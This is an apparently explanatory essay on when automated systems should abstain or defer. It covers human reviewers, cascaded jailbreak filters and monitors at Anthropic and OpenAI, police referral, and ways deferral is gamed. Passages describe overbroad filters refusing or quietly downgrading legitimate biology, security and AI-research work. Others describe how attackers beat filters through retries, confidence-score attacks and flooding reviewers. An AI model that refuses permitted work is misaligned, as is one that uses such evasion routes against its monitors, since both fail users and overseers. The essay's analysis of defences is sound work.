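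Patriot crews stop checking the system because nothing happens for long periods and it is usually right. When something goes wrong, they have to work out the situation and intervene almost at once. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, 11 years before Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. Hawley concludes that an inadequately trained crew leaves the system in effect fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

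Hawley bases this argument on experience and earlier research, not an experiment, and accepts that a mass missile attack may require automatic fire. The argument applies less to deferral than to general supervision, because a reviewer who must decide each deferred case has a definite task, much like an operator in semi-automatic mode. It is therefore a reason to prefer explicit deferral to a vague duty to oversee everything. But if 99.8% of the queue is harmless, clearing cases can become routine too, and the reviewer's job starts to resemble the one Hawley describes.

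### What makes reviewers better

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has given their own. Kunar tested this with 20 people who had no training in radiology. In each condition, each person looked at 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancer that Kunar had pasted in. A red box marked the right spot for 60% of the cancers and the wrong spot for 20%, and the rest had no box. People missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared with the image, and 21% when they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the boxes. False alarms did not differ significantly.

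The improvement came from cases where the box was in the wrong place. When it was in the right place, people who saw it late missed slightly more cancers than those who saw it from the start, so delaying the box helps most when the machine is often wrong. Making the boxes optional worked badly in a separate experiment, where people asked for them on only 34% of images and missed 32% of the cancers. Kunar also cites evidence that people search an image less thoroughly at first if they expect the machine's marks to appear afterwards.

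Radiologists have used a similar arrangement on a large scale. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a "safety net" asked radiologists to reconsider examinations that the AI found suspicious. It appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted the warning in 1,077 of them and rejected it in the rest, so they did not accept it automatically. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though a second reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

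Test cases inserted among real ones can measure reviewers' performance, and may also reduce misses by making targets seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 test displays with a T, and pointing it out after each answer, helped students find more of the Ts in the original displays without a significant increase in false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the test cases. Test cases based on last year's dangerous requests may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a new type.

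Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms.

Test cases also take up reviewers' time. Raising the share of dangerous cases in the 50,000-case queue from 0.16% to 5% would take about 2,550 test cases a day, or six or seven more reviewers. That is far fewer than the 125 needed after halving the threshold, and the test cases might help reviewers find as many additional dangerous cases. If the miss rate fell from 20% to 15%, reviewers would find 68 of the 80 real dangerous cases instead of 64.

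Giving people more time seems to help less than one might expect. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay before answering among the remedies that failed to eliminate the prevalence effect, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with and without time limits. A chance to correct the last answer is easy to provide and helped in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, so a review tool should probably have an undo button. But people may not look thoroughly the second time. When Kunar's participants saw the boxes and could reconsider, they answered in about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds the first time.

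Hawley puts more weight on training. Before 2003, Patriot crews mostly practised rote drills. Hawley recommends hands-on practice with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's identifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

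## Passing doubtful cases to a stronger classifier: filters for dangerous content

Human reviewers are too slow for most of the decisions a chatbot's filter makes. Users expect an answer within seconds, and the answer appears while the model is still producing it.

Dangerous requests are also extremely rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates from past conversations that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by the GPT-5.6 Sol model would break the company's rule against harassment. Serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon are presumably much rarer.

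These filters therefore send most deferred cases to another model. They usually do this with a cascade, a chain of classifiers in which one that uses little compute passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. People review only a small number of accounts at the end.

### A cheap probe and a full classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They wrote a "constitution" that sets out what the model may and may not help with, and used it to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that checked what users wrote and another that checked the model's answers. Together, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also increased the computation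 needed by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Checking the question and answer separately could miss answers in coded language, which can look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the conversation. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the computation required rose by another 50%. The researchers then put a check that needs much less computation in front of the new classifier.

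That check is a linear probe. A language model computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) that it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The probe requires almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

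The probe produces a score at every token, and one false alarm can stop an answer. If each harmless token had a one in a million chance of setting off a false alarm, about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token answers would be stopped. To prevent this, the researchers average the scores over neighbouring tokens, using a window of 16 in training.

Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a dangerous exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore weight each token in proportion to e^score, which concentrates training on the tokens that look most dangerous. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty.

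If the probe's score exceeds a limit, the exchange goes to the full classifier, a specially trained version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are on a log-odds scale, where zero means even odds. If the probe gives 2 (probably dangerous) and the classifier gives −3 (probably harmless), the final score is −0.25, slightly on the harmless side.

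Adding the log-odds from the probe and the full classifier with almost equal weights is close to what Ralston did with aircraft sensors, since adding log-odds ranks cases in the same way as multiplying likelihood ratios. Combining scores works best when the two sources make different mistakes. On past attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the full classifier's than a second ordinary classifier's scores did, and adding the probe improved detection more than adding the second classifier.

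### One million exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They ran it in shadow mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The table applies those rates to a million exchanges. The figures in the last column are invented, based on assuming that 10 of the exchanges are dangerous and that the probe and the full system each catch 95% of the dangerous ones that reach them.

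| Outcome | Exchanges | Dangerous exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the probe | 945,000 | 0.5 |
| Escalated to the full classifier | 55,000 | 9.5 |
| Cleared after escalation | 54,500 | 0.5 |
| Refused | 500 | 9 |

Almost all of the 55,000 escalations are false alarms, but 99% of them end with the user getting a normal answer. If the probe had to decide alone at the same limit, it would refuse all 55,000. In the cascade, a false alarm by the probe uses only some computing time. The cost of abstaining, A, is therefore tiny, and so is A/M, the limit below which the system should clear a case.

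Escalating the same share of exchanges to human reviewers would be impractical. At 400 reviews per person per day, a service with a million exchanges a day would need about 138 reviewers, and users would wait much longer for their answers.

However, the full classifier can't correct the probe's misses. It never checks the other 945,000 exchanges, so even a perfect classifier could find only 9.5 of the 10 dangerous ones. It therefore makes sense to set the probe's limit mainly to avoid misses and the final limit mainly to avoid false alarms. In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first limit to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

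The system could also run the full classifier on every exchange. With the invented catch rates, that would find about one more dangerous exchange in every two million, but use roughly 14 times as much computation. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much harm one answer can do.

About 98% of the refusals in this example are mistakes, even though a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 1,800. That error rate might be tolerable for a system that refuses one exchange in 2,000, but a refusal would be a poor basis for reporting anyone to the police.

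### Where the improvement came from

In the headline comparison, the newer system refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system, and needed about 1% extra computing instead of 23.7%. But Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 design and measured it alongside their newer ones.

| System | Computing cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% |
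| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the drop in refusals had already happened in the rebuilt version of the old design, so the cascade can't have caused that part of it. Different traffic or training data may explain it. The final system refused about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade of two classifiers, but used one-eighth as much computing. Scientists may receive a disproportionate share of those refusals, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

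The saving in computing is more clearly due to the cascade. The final system uses about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the exchange classifier on all traffic. Newer models and more efficient software cut the computing the full classifier needs to about a third, and most of the remaining saving comes from running it on only 5.5% of traffic.

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack the final system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got detailed answers to all eight. The cascade of two classifiers had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, but one finding is too little evidence to show that the newer system is safer.

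### Sending the request to a weaker model

A filter can also abstain by passing a request to a less capable model, as Anthropic's does for Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the filter sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified users of the switch. Its classifiers screened for dangerous requests and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic reported at launch that switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

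The earlier formulas for harmful delay also apply here. Suppose refusing a harmless request does 10 units of harm, answering it with the weaker model does 1, and giving an attacker the stronger model's full help does 10,000. If the weaker model does 1% as much harm in an attacker's hands, it should answer when the probability of danger is between about 0.01% and 8%. Below that range the stronger model should answer, and above it the system should refuse.

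If the weaker model is half as useful to the attacker, the range shrinks to between 0.02% and 0.18%. Downgrading therefore becomes a worse substitute for refusal as fallback models improve, unless the fallback has a good filter of its own. Anthropic has added such filters. By August 2026, Fable 5 was passing its flagged requests to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic says Opus 5 passes some of its own flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

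Unlike a second blood test or a human reviewer, the weaker model doesn't settle whether the case was dangerous. A harmless user gets a worse answer, and the system gets no information that would let it restore the better one. The model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it. Anthropic warns that even after the user changes it, the original request may trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation.

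The 5% figure is also an average across all users. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to its fallback. If those topics made up 4% of sessions and 90% of those sessions triggered the fallback, the overall rate would still be below 5% if 1% of all other sessions triggered it. A biologist could then hardly have used the new model at work, even though most other people would seldom have noticed the filter.

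Several kinds of legitimate user complained. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. This is one user's report, but it is consistent with Anthropic's decision to make the filter very broad. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

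AI researchers objected to a different safeguard, one that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. They included both critics of Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the limit visible. This seems the most serious of the complaints, because users who don't know about a downgrade may trust a poor result or blame their own work instead of rephrasing the request or using another tool.

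The filter then became stricter in one area and looser in another. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also causes the extra false alarms in routine coding mentioned earlier.

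Anthropic also found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Switching those requests to Opus 4.8 therefore did little to reduce the harm unless Opus's own safeguards stopped the answer. Anthropic defends blocking them as part of a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones, so that an attack that gets slightly past the filter reaches only the margin. The argument is reasonable, but it means that people whose requests fall inside the margin have them blocked because of other people's attacks.

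The August update to the biology filter did little for professional researchers. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company says it started with such a broad filter because perfecting one first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

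Researchers can apply to a verification programme that gives them looser safeguards. Verification moves them into a group with a lower base rate of misuse, which no improvement in the classifier can do. The same question about a virus is therefore much weaker evidence of danger from a vetted laboratory than from an anonymous account. But verification is slow, excludes people without a recognised institution, and fails if an attacker takes over a trusted account.

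### OpenAI's tiered monitors

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade is a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, decides where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic check is probably easier to build, and it doesn't have to judge intent. However, it also escalates harmless questions on these subjects, such as biology homework, and a request disguised as another subject may never reach the safety reasoner.

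GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, added classifiers that monitor the activations of its two larger models, Sol and Terra. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue. Pausing is a sensible default because it delays a harmless user by only a few seconds, and nobody can take back an answer once the user has read it.

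OpenAI tested its monitors on deliberately difficult cases. The table shows the share of high-risk cases they caught when checking the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that the errors of the two checks are independent.

| Area | Prompt | Answer | Overall | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
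| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If "overall" means that at least one check caught the case, checking the prompt adds very little in cybersecurity, because the cases that get past one check mostly get past the other. The table also gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI chose good limits. The company says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can get in the way of harmless users. These users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, much as Anthropic's users can, but they have to choose to do so.

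OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers and adds that the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. This is the reverse of a verification programme and has the same justification. An early false alarm can also make later ones more likely, because a user wrongly marked as risky then faces a stricter filter.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the safeguards of both models. Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%, which roughly halved the misses. But the share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% with Sol to 95.3% with Astra, an almost fivefold rise in false alarms.

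Whether this is an improvement depends on the base rate. If one biology request in 10,000 were dangerous and these rates held in ordinary use, the change would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 2,200 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably put the ratio far higher for help with a pandemic virus, but it would be lower for help that a textbook also provides. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the unfiltered model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of how mutations affect a virus's pandemic potential.

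Strict filters can also block nearly all legitimate work of some kinds. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of a set of defensive tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw. With the looser settings that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. In practice, then, defenders need to be vetted to use Astra for these tasks.

Astra has another monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as deleting files or transferring private data. The monitor runs alongside the model and can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. The model continues by default, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor steps in. Pausing every action for a check would avoid this, but could greatly slow down a model that works on a task for hours.

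Human review happens mainly at the account level. Accounts that cross a risk threshold get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI can then monitor the user more closely, tighten the filter, limit access to sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Like the five declarations in Ralston's air-defence example, these graded responses let the company act on moderate suspicion without treating the user as an attacker.

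### When to tell the police

The account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, went through most of these steps before OpenAI banned it without telling the police. Conversations describing violent scenarios triggered the automated flag (CGTN, 2026). According to O'Leary, human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police.

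CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) confirms that OpenAI staff had considered a referral. About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by the law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

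It makes sense to require more evidence for a referral to the police than for a ban, because a wrongly reported user may get a police visit, while a wrongly banned user loses access to a chatbot.

In OpenAI's standard for a referral, "credible" is a requirement about probability and "imminent" is about time, so a case can meet one without meeting the other. The attack came eight months after the review. If the conversations gave no sign of a date or a plan, the reviewers could have applied the standard correctly and still missed someone who went on to kill. An imminence requirement suits a service that expects to see further warnings before an attack. It is much less suitable when the service is about to ban the user, because the ban ends the conversations in which those warnings might appear.

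The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). So the company had not connected her later activity to the earlier warning.

eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that, besides loosening its referral criteria, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up clearer direct contacts with the Canadian authorities. Better detection seems the easiest of these changes to defend, since it could give reviewers more evidence without requiring them to report more people.

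Lowering the threshold for referral gives the police more private conversations of people who pose no threat. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent content, five of which belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict standard, they might refer 50 accounts, including one of the five. Under a looser standard, they might refer 1,000, including three. They would identify two more attackers, but they would also give the police the private conversations of 948 more people who were not going to hurt anyone. Some of these people would be novelists, and others would be describing violent thoughts because they wanted help. If people who want help learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop asking for it.

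These numbers are invented. Preventing two massacres could easily justify 948 careful phone calls, but it would be a weaker justification for 948 armed visits. The police also might not have time to investigate 1,000 reports properly. A company could reduce the harm by sending only the relevant messages and agreeing beforehand with the police on how they will respond.

The fact that the new criteria would have caught this attacker is only weak evidence that they are well chosen. Almost any threshold looks too high after it has missed a case, and OpenAI could also have caught this attacker by referring every account that its reviewers banned for violent content. To judge the new standard, the Canadian government would also need to know how many other accounts OpenAI refers to the police under it and what happens to the account holders.

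## How abstention is gamed

Unlike a patient with a blocked artery, who has no reason to hide it from a doctor, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon has a strong reason to hide that and can rephrase the request after each refusal. Other people gain from influencing when a system abstains. A saboteur may want to keep reviewers too busy to notice something, a lender may want to turn people away without openly refusing them, and an AI developer may want a high test score.

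### Trying again after a refusal

Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of dangerous requests and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a filter misses 0.1% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of getting at least one through is 1% after 10 attempts, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Keeping that chance to 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a miss rate of about 0.001%. Confirming that rate would take about 300,000 dangerous test requests without a miss.

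Limiting each attacker to 10 attempts would help as much as making the filter 100 times better, and is probably much easier. A service can do this by suspending accounts after a few flagged requests.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Someone who repeats a failed request word for word will probably fail again, so 1,000 copies may be barely more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker can learn from refusals, and a method that works once may work again for anyone who hears about it. An attacker needs only one serious vulnerability, and outside testers found a single one in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's latest filter.

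Account limits also catch harmless people. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and the service suspends anyone with three flags in a year. If false alarms were spread evenly, the service would suspend about 1.4% of harmless users who had 1,000 exchanges a year. A biologist with the same number of exchanges, whose work triggers the filter 1% of the time, would get about 10 flags and almost certainly be suspended. It seems better for repeated flags to lead to a human review that considers the person's occupation.

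A service that keeps a history of each user's requests can also treat each flag as evidence about the person. In the earlier example of a probe and a full classifier, a refusal had a likelihood ratio of about 1,800. If one new account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, a refusal on an account's first request raises the probability that it belongs to an attacker to about 1.8%. A second refusal on the next request would raise it to 97% if the filter's errors were independent. That figure is much too high because the errors are rarely independent. For example, a harmless question about a virus that triggers the filter once is likely to trigger it again when the user rewords it.

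Limiting attempts and remembering past ones don't work if the attacker can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after OpenAI banned her first one. Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, but they also keep out some legitimate users. In air defence, the attacker loses a missile or an aircraft with each failed attempt, which limits the number of attempts without any effort by the defender.

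### Corrupting the confidence score

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on image classifiers that changes their confidence scores but not their labels, the usual target in such research. Tiny changes to photos lowered a model's confidence when its answer was right and raised it when its answer was wrong. The model's accuracy stayed the same, but its confidence no longer showed which answers to trust. In one example, the attack made a model more confident when it mislabeled a pair of binoculars as a tank than when it correctly labeled a real tank.

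After the strongest attack on one standard model, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong. In the worst case, a model that gets 22% of photos wrong would be more confident in every mistake than in any correct answer, so a user who accepted just the most confident 22% of its answers would get only errors. The attack worked on four ways of measuring confidence, including a network trained to abstain, and did not require access to the model's internals.

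This kind of attack can turn an abstention into a miss. Suppose a system abstains on scores between 10% and 90%, and a dangerous case scores 30%. A reviewer therefore sees the case. If a small change lowers the score to 5%, the system calls the case ordinary and no reviewer sees it. The system would also have called the case ordinary at 30% if it had been forced to choose, so an operator who monitors only the accuracy of these forced choices would not notice the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could get the lender to approve many applicants who will default without lowering the model's measured accuracy.

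The attacker has to know the correct label of each case, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks. This is less of an obstacle for someone hiding a single dangerous case, because they already know what it is. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested the attack on everyday photos, so their results don't show how easily it would work on a medical scan or a content filter. The best protection is probably a second source of evidence that the attacker cannot alter, such as a radar track to compare with an image.

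### Flooding the reviewers

Some attackers want the system to abstain more often. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) on attackers who tamper with a model's training data so that it abstains on many more inputs. This either makes the service less available or sends more cases to expensive human reviewers.

An attacker with no access to the training data could instead send large numbers of borderline cases. The earlier filter's 125 reviewers handle 50,000 deferred cases a day and catch 64 of the 80 rare ones. If an attacker adds another 50,000 cases and the reviewers pick from the queue at random, they will see about 40 of the rare cases and catch about 32. They may catch even fewer, since people miss more targets when targets are rarer.

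The other half of the queue gets the default action. If the default is to clear, the flood lets dangerous cases through. If the default is to refuse, the flood shuts out harmless users, which may be what the attacker wanted.

An operator under this pressure may raise the lower limit so that the system clears more cases automatically. This shortens the queue immediately, but it could also clear the case that the flood was meant to hide. Rationing reviews is safer. If each account can have at most 10 reviews a day, and the service refuses its other borderline requests, an attacker needs 5,000 accounts to force 50,000 reviews in a day. An account that sends hundreds of borderline requests a day is also suspicious.

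Rationing would not help much against the attack that Lorenz and colleagues studied, because the extra abstentions would come from ordinary users. The operator would have to go back to an earlier model or retrain on clean data. An air-defence crew has no accounts to ration, so it has to find other ways to deal with decoys.

### When the operator feigns uncertainty

The operator of a system can also misuse abstention. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but fears a discrimination case. The lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a long review with difficult requirements, until many give up. Regulators see few outright rejections, and the lender can say it was being careful.

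To show that this is practical, they built a training method called Mirage. Outside the targeted group, the model learns in the normal way. Inside it, the model learns to give the correct answer only slightly more probability than the others:

probability of the correct answer = ε + (1 − ε)/C

where C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small bonus that keeps the correct answer in front. For a loan that will either be repaid or not, C is 2. With ε at 0.2, the model learns to be 60% confident about everyone in the group, however clear their cases are. A lender that requires 80% confidence would then refer nearly all of them for review.

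Mirage changed accuracy within each targeted group by less than 0.2 percentage points, so an audit of accuracy would not detect it. It did change calibration, and the last column of the table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy among all predictions at the confidence level Mirage aimed for.

| Prediction | Targeted group | Average calibration error before | After | Gap at the targeted level |
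|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home-improvement loan | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| High income | Married people in professional jobs | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photo | White men | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object in a photo | Willow trees | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |

In the loan data, the model classified 94% of the targeted applicants correctly but was only about 60% confident, a gap of 34 points. The measured gap at that confidence level was only 11 points, presumably because the level also included other applicants for whom low confidence was warranted. The average gap over all applicants was even smaller.

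An auditor could measure these gaps easily with a copy of the model, but lenders treat their models as trade secrets. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that hidden information has some property without revealing anything else about it. The lender first commits to one model, so it cannot swap in another during the audit. It then runs the model on cases chosen by the auditor and proves that each score came from that model. Finally, it groups the scores by confidence level and proves whether the gap at every level is below a published limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

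Rabanser and colleagues proved that an operator can alter a network's scores for one chosen group while leaving every other score unchanged. Proving that the scores came from the model would therefore not by itself rule out manipulation, because the operator may have trained the model to produce misleading scores.

The proof took 0.42 seconds for each loan applicant, so an audit of 10,000 applicants would take about 70 minutes. The reported time for the model that estimates age was 333 seconds per photo, so 1,000 photos would take nearly four days. Models as large as those behind chatbots would presumably take far longer.

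The auditor's cases also have to include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those people from the test data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. The targeted applicants made up about 2% of the loan data, so a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 22 of them. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a group can collect more cases from it, but one who doesn't know which group to check may miss the discrimination.

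The audit result doesn't prove a lender's intent, good or bad. Models are often badly calibrated by accident, so a lender could fail without meaning to mislead anyone. A lender that neglected to collect data about a group could pass, because it would be genuinely uncertain about the group's members. So could a lender with well-calibrated scores and a deliberately slow review process. A regulator should therefore also check how long referred applicants wait and how many eventually get a loan, which requires no cryptography.

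### Flattering figures and looser limits

An operator can also make a system look better by deferring hard cases to human reviewers. Suppose a model gets 99% of 900 easy cases right and 60% of 100 hard ones, which is 95.1% overall. If it defers the hard cases, its reported accuracy rises to 99%. If the reviewers also get 60% of them right, the public is no better off, but 40 errors have moved from the model's record to the reviewers'. Deferring may still be sensible if reviewers do better than the model on those cases, but the reported accuracy can't show whether they do because it excludes deferred cases.

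Commercial pressure mostly pushes filters the other way, towards fewer abstentions and refusals. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the filter made about 490 false refusals and let one dangerous request through. Each false refusal may bring a complaint from a paying customer, while the miss may never be noticed. A manager who loosens the limits therefore sees the benefits within days. If the change doubled the risk of a disaster from 1% to 2% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster in the next five years.

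Outsiders can't easily judge a company that relaxes its filter, because a better classifier and a looser threshold can both reduce the number of switches to a weaker model. Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology filter may have been purely an improvement, but to know that, an outsider would need to see how many dangerous requests each version missed on the same test.

### Tests that reward guessing

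Abstention lowers language models' scores on most tests, which gives developers a different reason to discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this is one reason models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right expects p points if it answers and none if it abstains, so it maximizes its expected score by always answering. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average.

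Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading scale might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contained a falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also argue against tests that measure only accuracy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

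They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated limit t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a limit of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. Some exams for people work in a similar way, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

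Kalai and colleagues want the test to state the penalty for a wrong answer because a model should abstain more often when the penalty is higher. One model can adjust to a stated penalty and do well at every level, but no single model can be best at every level if the penalty is unstated. They also want to add penalties to the popular benchmarks instead of creating more separate tests of honesty, because developers have little reason to care about separate tests if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

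The proposal is a clear improvement for general-knowledge questions. But like Chow's rule, it applies one confidence threshold to all answers, which does not suit a rare and dangerous class. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish between small and large errors. They consider penalties based on real-world harm impractical because these depend on how the model is used. A hospital testing a triage tool knows how the tool will be used, so it could set separate penalties for misses and false alarms.

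Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, penalises wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual questions. When it launched the benchmark, the firm argued that grading without penalties encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It accepted that guessing can be useful elsewhere, for example in coding, where an attempt that might fail is often worth making.

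The benchmark's net score runs from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That is a penalty of 1 point, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

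Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It then removed questions that had become too easy. On the new set, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 50%, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models guessed more, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, so the company evidently understood the problem.

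A low rate does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Earlier in the year, Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

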